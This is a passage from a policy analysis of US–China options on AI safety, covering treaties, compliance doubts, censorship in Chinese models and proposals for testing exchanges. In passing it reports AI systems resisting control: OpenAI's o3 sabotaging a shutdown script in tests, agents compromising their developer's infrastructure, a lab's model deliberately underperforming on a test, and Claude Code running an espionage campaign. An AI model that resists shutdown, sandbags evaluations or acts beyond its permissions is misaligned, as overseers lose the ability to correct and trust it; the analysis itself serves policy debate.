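It also calls for the whole industry to publish its model weights, so that no government has to guess what a rival has built. Mallaby wants a broad agreement with China too, but one under which both countries would stop weights from being published. The proposals differ because they address different threats. Publishing weights makes a surprise by a rival state less likely, but it also gives criminals a model that nobody can take back.

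The idea of a broad agreement predates these proposals. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued for AI arms control in Foreign Affairs in 2023. That same year, some of the Western and Chinese scientists who had written a joint paper on the risks of advanced AI met and jointly called for safety research and policies to prevent those risks, according to The Diplomat (2024). Their meeting began the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Other researchers, including Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* and Knight and Singer (2026) in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, want the two governments to attempt less. Their ideas belong with selective cooperation.

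### Would both sides comply?

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that both governments would comply with an agreement because both would gain from it. Even if each would rather both be careful than both be reckless, it might most prefer to be reckless while the other is careful, since it would then pull ahead and face less danger from abroad. A government with those preferences would willingly sign an agreement and then break it. The Center for American Progress says the two sides need only understand how severe the risks are. That might persuade them to sign, but it isn't obviously enough to make them comply.

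An AI system that escapes human control is likely to harm its own developer first, as OpenAI found when its agents compromised parts of its research infrastructure. A government that took this risk seriously would have little reason to cheat on an agreement, because it would mainly be endangering itself. Cheating is more tempting with misuse. Mallaby himself points out that China might restrict a powerful hacking model at home while letting its companies export an open-weight version, because the damage would fall on Western networks.

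NIPP, an American defence think tank, thinks Beijing would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat (NIPP, 2026). It argues that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. It also believes China wants a treaty because China is behind in AI. If so, China's enthusiasm for talks would be very weak evidence that it would keep its word.

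Compliance could also fail without any plan to cheat. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical in which Chinese regulators at first enforce a treaty, then give in to pressure from laboratories and local officials. They let one company underreport a training run and another deliberately underperform on a test, until a laboratory is close to building a forbidden system. Xi could sincerely want an agreement and still fail to enforce it, a possibility that the usual case for engagement misses because it treats "China" as a single actor.

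A Chinese official could doubt American compliance on similar grounds. The Center for American Progress says the Trump administration runs an unofficial licensing system for advanced models and keeps its terms secret. Beijing cannot check whether American companies follow secret terms.

Mallaby answers the charge that China is untrustworthy by asking how reliable the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, since the United States made nuclear agreements with Moscow anyway. McGuire replies that Beijing sees arms control as something the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that inspectors can draw a fairly clear line between peaceful nuclear power and weapons, while the same AI model can help with both scientific research and lethal attacks. Inspectors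 could track computing power, as Brundage and Werner suggest, but that would not show what a model was for.

### What talks can change

Sceptics can add that shared danger has often failed to produce any agreement, as at the Geneva meeting in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China sent foreign policy experts there to meet American technical experts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes cooperation on AI policy between the two countries as having collapsed, even as joint research continued. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

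The advocates' best reply is that governments act on what they believe about each other, and that talks can change those beliefs. Bessent refuses a pause because of what he believes about China, and he could be wrong. Mallaby went to China in 2026 after friends in the Biden administration told him that people in China did not care about AI safety. In about 30 conversations over eight days, he found that academics and company leaders raised the subject themselves. His Chinese translator warned him not to make too much of this, saying that few people in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate. Thirty conversations on a book tour cannot show what the leadership wants, but they are evidence against the claim that nobody in China is interested in AI safety.

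Talks are more likely to change minds if they include evidence that was damaging to reveal. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, says that honestly showing China what American researchers are observing would be "a huge way to influence China", and calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to play the attack down, and a dozen American states are suing the company over its safety measures, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Chinese officials might find evidence from the attack more convincing than the hypothetical dangers the Americans described in Geneva.

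Talks can also change beliefs in harmful ways. A briefing on what American AI agents can do might persuade Beijing to build its own faster. Still, McGuire agrees that the two governments should talk. He said at a CFR panel that dialogue could help each understand the risks, VOA reported. But he rejects Mallaby's suggestion that the United States might trade chips for an agreement.

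## The case for containment

People who favour containment would refuse that trade because they see a powerful Chinese AI industry as a danger in itself, however careful its engineers are. On values, they argue that China's one-party state uses AI to censor and watch people, and would write those uses into global rules. On power, they argue that AI makes a country stronger in war, espionage and business, so China gains at America's expense. On technology transfer, they argue that cooperation passes know-how to whichever side is behind, which for now is China.

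Politicians often combine these arguments, but any one of them can fail while the others hold. If China became a democracy, the worry about values would fade, but the worry about power might not. If Chinese developers took the lead, the Americans would learn more from working together than the Chinese would.

### Censorship, surveillance and global rules

Chinese law requires AI companies to censor. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) oblige companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or that harms the nation's image. A company that finds users doing something illegal must keep the records and report the activity to the authorities. Other duties in the measures, such as preventing discrimination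 and protecting privacy, would also be acceptable to a European regulator.

The best-known example of surveillance is in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police there used and found that it flagged people to investigate for behaviour such as using too much electricity. The app predates today's language models, which could process far more of what people write than any police force could read.

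The 2023 measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not require companies to censor what they offer elsewhere. Chinese models still carry some of the censorship abroad. In 2025, the US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The announcement was partly salesmanship, since the commerce secretary used it to declare that American AI "dominates", and readers can't tell from the ratio how often either group of models repeated these narratives.

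CAISI published actual rates that December, after testing a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* puts the model's agreement with party talking points at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI does not seem to have published a test for party narratives since. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart tested a newer Moonshot model, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking. A writer in Just Security who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. The writer recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

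Tests by other groups are less reassuring about languages other than Chinese. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on more than 100 prompts given to chatbots from DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba, whose answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, covers questions to Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the country named in the question.

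Censorship in Chinese models can be removed, however. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. Researchers put the same question to a model distilled from it, which answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". American models have the problem too. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This is probably because they learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered, and a ban on Chinese models would not fix that.

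The evidence so far concerns Chinese law and products. There is less evidence that Beijing would write censorship and surveillance into global rules. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a Chinese article from June 2026 that favours "using technology to carry rules", which its author thinks is more persuasive than exporting rules alone. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and some American critics expect Beijing to set the rules there. But neither the article nor the proposal shows that those rules would require censorship, and Beijing might be content as long as nobody else's rules forbade it.

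### The Soviet reply

An advocate of engagement can also point out that the Soviet Union rejected liberal values and still signed treaties with the United States. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere aimed to reduce fallout without requiring the Soviet Union to free its press or the United States to approve of Soviet prisons.

This reply is persuasive for shared hazards, such as a machine deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but weak for questions about what governments may do to their own citizens. Negotiators could hardly write a common standard for facial recognition without deciding whether the police may use it to find dissidents. The values argument is therefore a better reason to keep some subjects out of talks with China than to refuse talks altogether.

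Censorship could still damage an agreement on a shared hazard by hiding accidents. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* examines how three Chinese state outlets covered a study in the journal Nature. The study found that training a model on a small set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This happened with both an OpenAI model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but the state outlets implied that the tested models were ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Officials who keep a flaw in a Chinese model out of the newspapers might also be slow to report an accident over the incident channel.

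### Power as a relative gain

The power argument would apply to a rival with any kind of government. A country makes a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's. Suppose the American and Chinese navies both adopted an AI tool that was very good at finding submarines. Both would get better at finding submarines, but the country that relied more on hiding its own would be worse off than before. People who reason this way judge cooperation by who gains more, even when both sides gain.

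The House Select Committee on China concluded in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing wants to control every layer of AI, from chips to applications, partly to strengthen its military. Colville summarises a journal article by officers researching AI on the Joint Staff of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. They expected AI to help with drones, supply lines and fast decisions in battle. They also worried that soldiers would not trust a system whose reasoning they could not see, and asked who would be responsible for a war crime. Colville warns that the military may have allowed the article to be published in order to send a signal or to mislead.

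The economic part of the argument has become more prominent in 2026 because so many American companies use Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. In their foreword, they compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models would be harder to remove than telecoms equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

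Airbnb told the committees that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees' chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Unlike export controls, which restrict China's supplies, this kind of containment restricts its customers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, explains that Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little, so more people use them, and that wide use helps the laboratories improve the next version. Developers had already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's models.

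Fedasiuk (2026) estimates in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that the Chinese share of global AI work rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. He points out that Chinese developers are subject to the National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist the state. But a model running on an American company's own computers need not send anything back to its developer, so Beijing's power over a developer such as Moonshot does not by itself give it power over every copy of Moonshot's model, Kimi.

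Some of the danger in these accounts has little to do with relative gains. The House chairmen describe breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 by an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They call this an early warning, but they do not identify the attacker in their foreword. If the attacker was a criminal, China gained nothing, and the case supports Mallaby's argument for a joint ban on dangerous open-weight models at least as much as it supports theirs.

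CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence policy, recommends judging Chinese AI by what it can do as well as by how far behind it is (CNAS 2026). That seems right for hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model five months older. A five-month American lead does little to protect a bank attacked with the Chinese model. If a danger like this threatens both countries about equally, a relative-gains argument gives no reason to refuse an agreement about it.

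A country can gain a lot of strength from using AI in drones, factories and spying without building a system that matches humans at everything. The power argument for containment therefore still applies even if China isn't racing to build such a system, as supporters of engagement sometimes object. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a practical tool instead, which weakens the claim that whoever builds such a system first will win outright.

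### The 2025 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The model carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign on its own, at times making several requests a second. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives this account, based on Anthropic's report. Anthropic called it the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI.

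If Anthropic identified the group correctly, the campaign is good evidence that AI strengthens Chinese intelligence, because a few people could run an operation that once needed many. It is weaker evidence for chip controls, since the group used an American model on American infrastructure and did not need Chinese chips. A developer that checked its customers more carefully would have had a better chance of stopping the group.

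Michaela Dodge, a researcher at NIPP, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, also see bad faith in the timing, since the disclosure came about three months after Premier Li offered China as an architect of global AI rules. But governments commonly spy on countries they negotiate with, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI ruled out using it for espionage. The campaign shows that Beijing will use AI against American targets when no rule forbids it, which leaves open how it would act under a rule.

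### Passing know-how to the side that is behind

If two laboratories share everything, the one that knows less gains more. Mahmood (2026), testifying to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly described a larger gap, telling investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of American compute and was two years behind as a result, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

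Dodge and Hochberg think shared governance helps a country in this position in two ways, because it gains technology while the leader waits for regulators. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to pool nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, and in their notes they give India, Pakistan and Iran as examples. They conclude that such a framework spreads dual-use technology to countries determined to make weapons with it.

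The comparison with Atoms for Peace fits some kinds of AI cooperation much better than others. Atoms for Peace transferred technology, and joint research on training methods might do the same, but an emergency phone line would transfer almost none. The permissive action links that Washington shared with Moscow are also a counterexample.

Most of the technology transfer that supporters of containment object to happens without any cooperation. The House Homeland Security Committee describes distillation through fraudulent accounts. Dodge and Hochberg mention smuggled chips, and Chinese customers who reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally cut off access in China. Cancelling safety talks would not have prevented any of this. Supporters of containment who reject the talks on these grounds need evidence that safety cooperation itself transfers technology.

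### Why Dodge and Hochberg want unilateral denial

Dodge and Hochberg's paper concludes from these worries that the United States should not seek an AI treaty with China at all, an unusually strict position. They argue that arms control can work for missiles because inspectors can count them and negotiators can agree on a maximum number. They call it a "category error" to treat AI the same way. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. Countries compete over chips, electricity, engineers and model weights, and the paper regards none of these as suitable for inspections or limits.

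Dodge and Hochberg then argue that China would cheat on a treaty while American courts enforced it at home. They claim that China has done the same with trade agreements, enjoying access to foreign markets while protecting its own. They also doubt that other countries would punish violations, since countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and lacked the will to respond. They think the Soviet Union complied poorly too, so the reply to the values argument that cites the Soviet Union does not persuade them. Their disagreement with that reply is about the arms-control record rather than values.

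Their alternative, which would not require China's consent, is to deny China the inputs that the United States and its allies control. They would restrict chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software, intellectual property and the movement of skilled people, and pressure allies to do the same. They also want restrictions on chips already sold abroad.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose at the end that Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, which they edited. Its ideas and structure came from a conversation between one of them and the model. Besides background, the section contains the claim that nobody can count or cap AI, the Atoms for Peace comparison, the espionage case and the call for unilateral denial. The prediction that China would cheat appears elsewhere in the paper. An argument isn't wrong because a machine drafted it, but a reader who trusts the paper because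 of its authors' expertise should trust this section somewhat less. The reader should also know that an Anthropic model wrote the account of the espionage case, which Anthropic itself reported.

The case against a treaty is also in tension with the case for denial. Dodge and Hochberg cite chip smuggling as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, but smuggling undermines export controls as well, and they admit that current enforcement falls far short. They could answer that denial requires less information, because Washington and its allies can refuse a sale without access to China, whereas a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese data centres. That is a real advantage, though it applies better to huge chipmaking machines than to chips, which are small enough to smuggle easily.

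A larger gap concerns loss of control, because keeping chips from China would not make an American model easier to shut down. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when testers told it to allow the shutdown. They infer that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but they also advise the United States to go "as quickly as possible".

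Denial may not work for long, either. The paper cites estimates that the West could keep its hold on key inputs for five to ten years. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) quotes analysts who expect Chinese AI's compute shortage to end in 24 to 36 months. If the shorter estimate is right, supporters of denial need a plan for when the shortage ends.

Andrew Harding, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a milder position than Dodge and Hochberg. Before the September summit he advised Trump to reject any agreement that sent China more advanced chips or weakened the existing controls. On AI guardrails, he said only that officials should be sceptical of any they could not verify or enforce. He wanted the two governments to announce no new promises until there was evidence that China was keeping those it made in May. He noted that China's soybean purchases had started late and that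 the sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly in trouble. His position would allow a narrow agreement that both sides could check, which Dodge and Hochberg don't believe is possible.

### Can Beijing want a treaty and reject limits?

Dodge and Hochberg write that China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control, but they put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero". Whether these claims contradict each other depends on the treaty.

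The two claims are consistent if Beijing wants a treaty it can break without getting caught, or if it wants credit for proposing rules and doesn't much care whether anyone adopts them.

They fit less well with the other motive that Dodge and Hochberg suggest, to slow the Americans down while China catches up. Under a ban on training any model larger than today's largest American ones, Chinese developers without enough chips to reach that size would lose nothing for now, while American developers would have to stop growing their models. Beijing could sign and comply with such a limit, and compliance would become difficult only once its developers caught up.

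The two motives also predict different behaviour. A government that plans to cheat should refuse inspectors, while one that wants to slow its rival should welcome them, because otherwise it can't know that the rival has slowed. Dodge and Hochberg attribute both motives to Beijing without saying which is stronger. If they count Chinese enthusiasm for a treaty as a sign that Beijing plans to cheat, and would count reluctance as hostility, then nothing Beijing did could change their minds.

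China does limit its own AI industry. Its censorship rules burden AI companies, and the House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Beijing can lift these limits whenever it likes, so they are weak evidence of whether it would keep a treaty. But they suggest that the party can make AI companies obey when it wants to, in which case widespread Chinese violations of a treaty would probably be the party's choice.

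Dodge and Hochberg conclude more cautiously that China will join an agreement only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage. A Chinese analyst could write the same about Washington, whose treasury secretary wants a lasting lead. An offer of limits with inspections on both sides would test their claim. None of the AI commitments the two governments have announced includes inspections, so Beijing has not yet had to accept or refuse them.

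## The case for narrow cooperation alongside rivalry

Supporters of selective cooperation think the United States and China can reduce some AI dangers without trusting each other or ending their competition over chips. Some want Washington to compete harder. Supporters disagree about what talks with Beijing can achieve, but none of the best-known proposals of 2026 would trade American chips for Chinese promises about safety.

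### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Scott Singer (2026) says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and should do so again. Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI with Singer, agrees.

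The case for the bargain is reasonable. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their country's AI. Chips are therefore probably Washington's strongest inducement. If the controls are also losing their effect, as Mallaby believes, it would make sense to trade them away while they still have some value.

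Sheehan objects that safety is the wrong thing to bargain for. Keeping advanced AI safe is a hard, changing problem, and he thinks a government that works on it only as a half-hearted concession will fail. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away. McGuire objects that the United States would have to hope both that China kept its promise and that it did not use its improved AI against American security.

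Sheehan's objection is strong for research, because funding cannot make researchers care about a problem they consider imaginary. It is weaker for simple duties, because a company can run a required test even if it resents the rule, and a ministry can report an accident without believing in runaway AI.

McGuire's objection is harder to answer, because the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, while China could stop its safety work at any time. Washington could deliver the chips in instalments and stop if China broke its promise, but it would first have to detect the breach.

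Refusing the bargain has a drawback too, since it leaves China with little to gain from the talks except safety. Singer and Sheehan think that is enough for a limited exchange, but McGuire thinks it is not enough for an agreement that would constrain China.

### Comparing ways to test models

Singer would confine the talks to the most extreme risks and begin with how to test for them. Few of the existing tests are standardised, and a model is harder to test than a car because its developer updates it after it goes on sale and users discover abilities that nobody knew it had. He suggests discussing, for example, how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before release.

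He also thinks neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He wants American officials to work with the leading developers to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or national security information, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

These limits make the exchange safer but also less useful. Advice on how to organise a red team is easy to share, but a Chinese tester would probably learn more from the prompts that succeeded in breaking a model. Sheehan suggests that the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange looks too risky. If that discussion became too broad, it would add little to what the companies have already published.

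Singer expects better results than in Geneva because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists could contribute to a discussion of testing, but weaker evidence about the Chinese government, which sent diplomats rather than scientists to Geneva.

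### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own developers safer because that protects its country, whatever the other does. He expects the most important decisions to come from inside the two countries rather than from negotiations between them.

The two countries have different strengths. American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer, and could share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade a human operator's control. China has more experience regulating AI. Its regulators make companies register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. The regulators built this system to control information online, but have since used it to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots. Sheehan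 thinks American officials could learn from how the system works, as Chinese policymakers already learn from American ideas, though he does not want the United States to copy rules that conflict with free speech.

Under Sheehan's plan, each side would tell the other about new threats, good ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities, and how its own rules work. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and people outside government could discuss the rest in "Track II" meetings. Sheehan writes that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure safety that precisely, but comparing safety gains with capability gains is a more practical test for negotiators than a ban on sharing anything that improves performance.

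The plan needs no treaty because neither side's precautions depend on a promise from the other. It also doesn't require trust. Sheehan argues that without any information, leaders in each country will assume the other has abandoned safety in order to win. Talking can correct that assumption. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", the Americans don't have to believe it, but as the talks go on they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about the problem. Sheehan admits that people who understand a risk may still do nothing about it.

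Another difficulty is that learning more about a rival is reassuring only if the rival is being careful. If American officials found that a leading Chinese laboratory barely tested its models, they would have a stronger reason to race.

The plan also depends on each government wanting to restrain its own developers. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus to pursue if they become possible.

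### Dialogue with maximum pressure

McGuire wrote his proposal shortly before the Beijing summit in May. He agrees that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to build a biological weapon, and that dealing with this will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries far more about falling further behind the United States. As long as Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, and do not fear punishment for cheating, he considers an effective agreement unattainable. He sees three ways to change that:

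- loosen the export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it behaves well;
- tighten the controls in a campaign of "maximum pressure" that widens the American lead;
- keep the present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Beijing's priorities.

McGuire rejects loosening the controls because American security would then depend on China's goodwill. He also rejects waiting, because he does not want a policy that succeeds only after a disaster. Waiting has some historical logic, since by his account American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the crisis of 1962. Within nine months of it, the two governments had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare.

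McGuire sees pressure as the remaining way to get China to cooperate. When he wrote, China was about eight months behind the United States, and he expected it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies made up some of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them through the cloud, or making their own with American tools. McGuire would close off all of these routes, which he thinks could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then see the gap growing, feel threatened by American models, and accept limits on themselves in return for even modest limits on the United States. He thinks they would comply because they would expect the United States to use its superior models to catch any cheating.

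The November rule on foreign data centres has since moved American policy partly in this direction. But Washington still licenses sales of the H200, which McGuire's campaign would presumably end.

McGuire gives a much stronger explanation of why Beijing might negotiate under pressure than of why Washington would. The bargain he describes requires the United States to accept some limits when it is furthest ahead. Bessent wants the American lead to last, and a president with a two-year lead might well decide to keep all of it.

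McGuire also doubts that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons will lead to similar ones, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. If Beijing confirmed the Shenzhen pledge on military decisions, and the two sides agreed on specific commitments under it, that would be evidence against his view.

### A lead that buys time

Anthropic's chief executive also wants a larger American lead, but for a different purpose. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has begun to help build its own successors and could improve faster than people can learn to control it. The attack on Hugging Face also persuaded him that developers need to slow down. Developers could keep training models, but he wants them to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have.

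He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers what might go wrong. Today's models offer far more to study, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, developers would give outside evaluators access to their offices and systems much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help where competition between the companies makes this legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators and had begun working with them by November.

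According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling, model theft and unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects a wider lead over the next three to five years to create more room for negotiating limits.

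The two countries would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. Later they might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the new incident channel and again called for safety coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

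Amodei and McGuire agree about the controls but would use the American lead in incompatible ways. McGuire wants Beijing to see the gap keep growing, while Amodei wants to give up some of it so that developers can be more cautious. Each month that American developers spend on caution could make the lead less frightening to Beijing. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors while the company prepares to go public. That is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't make him wrong.

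Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China in AI would be enough. Qian got no clear answer and concluded that the implicit target was "the larger, the better". Without a specific target, American companies could always say that the lead was still too small for them to slow down. Qian also argues that people underestimate the current American lead because they count Chinese advantages in electricity or talent that matter little at the frontier.

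Amodei may also overestimate how much ground American laboratories would lose to Chinese developers by slowing down. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Besides distilling American models, they save compute by using methods that American laboratories have already proved. If the American laboratories held each model back for six more months of testing, their Chinese rivals would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from.

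However, holding back a finished model does not slow development itself. According to the analysis, direct restrictions on American companies' compute or research methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without any agreement with Beijing.

### Talking before Beijing changes its view

Singer and Sheehan think talks can be useful now, because better testing makes a Chinese model safer even if Beijing never signs an agreement. McGuire expects the talks to build relationships that negotiators could use later, but not to change what the Chinese government wants. If Singer is right, Chinese delegations should start to include people who test models and can discuss their methods, but if McGuire is right, the delegations will keep bringing the discussion back to export controls.

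The four also have different aims. Sheehan would count a series of frank meetings as a success even if they never produced a treaty, while McGuire would see them as preparation for one. Singer wants the two countries to move towards baseline testing standards. Amodei hopes for eventual limits on how fast AI improves, which would require far more verification than the other aims.

McGuire's plan depends most on how Beijing responds to pressure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs strong AI but warns that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window" and provoke the kind of attack that Triolo describes. So far the pressure has been milder than McGuire wants, and it has not ended the talks. But Xi gave up nothing by calling for cooperation in Shenzhen, so his call doesn't show that pressure would make China accept a limit that required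 sacrifice.

### Bad faith and suspicion of a trap

Strict supporters of containment object that any dialogue legitimises a government that negotiates in bad faith. They argue that Beijing can appear responsible and complain about export controls while continuing to take American technology. Some also oppose American restraint. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump's view that winning comes first.

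Sheehan answers that the United States can leave if the Chinese side is not serious. Leaving would be harder than recommending it, because the AI dialogue is now one of the results that Trump and Xi announce at their summits. Officials on both sides therefore have a reason to hold another round even if the last one was worthless.

Advocates of engagement object that pressure makes the talks look like a trap. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". McGuire's essay would confirm a suspicious reader's fears, because it recommends safety talks as preparation for a negotiation in which "China would have little leverage". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to reveal as little as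 possible.

This objection applies less to Singer and Sheehan because the talks they propose don't depend on China becoming weaker. But the talks would still take place while Washington restricts China's access to chips, and Chinese officials may not care much about American authors' different reasons for wanting those restrictions.

The Toda Peace Institute criticizes Amodei on different grounds, arguing that the dangers he describes are too large for a coalition of democracies to govern. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification now, using methods designed for rivals with little trust in each other. China would then help write the rules from the beginning, whereas under Amodei's plan it might not see them until the democracies had agreed on them.

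## What Beijing wants and how seriously it takes AI risks

China has proposed global AI rules that combine support for safety with demands that Washington would find hard to accept. Xi announced the first set in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, then asked the Secretary-General to circulate these proposals to the General Assembly (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

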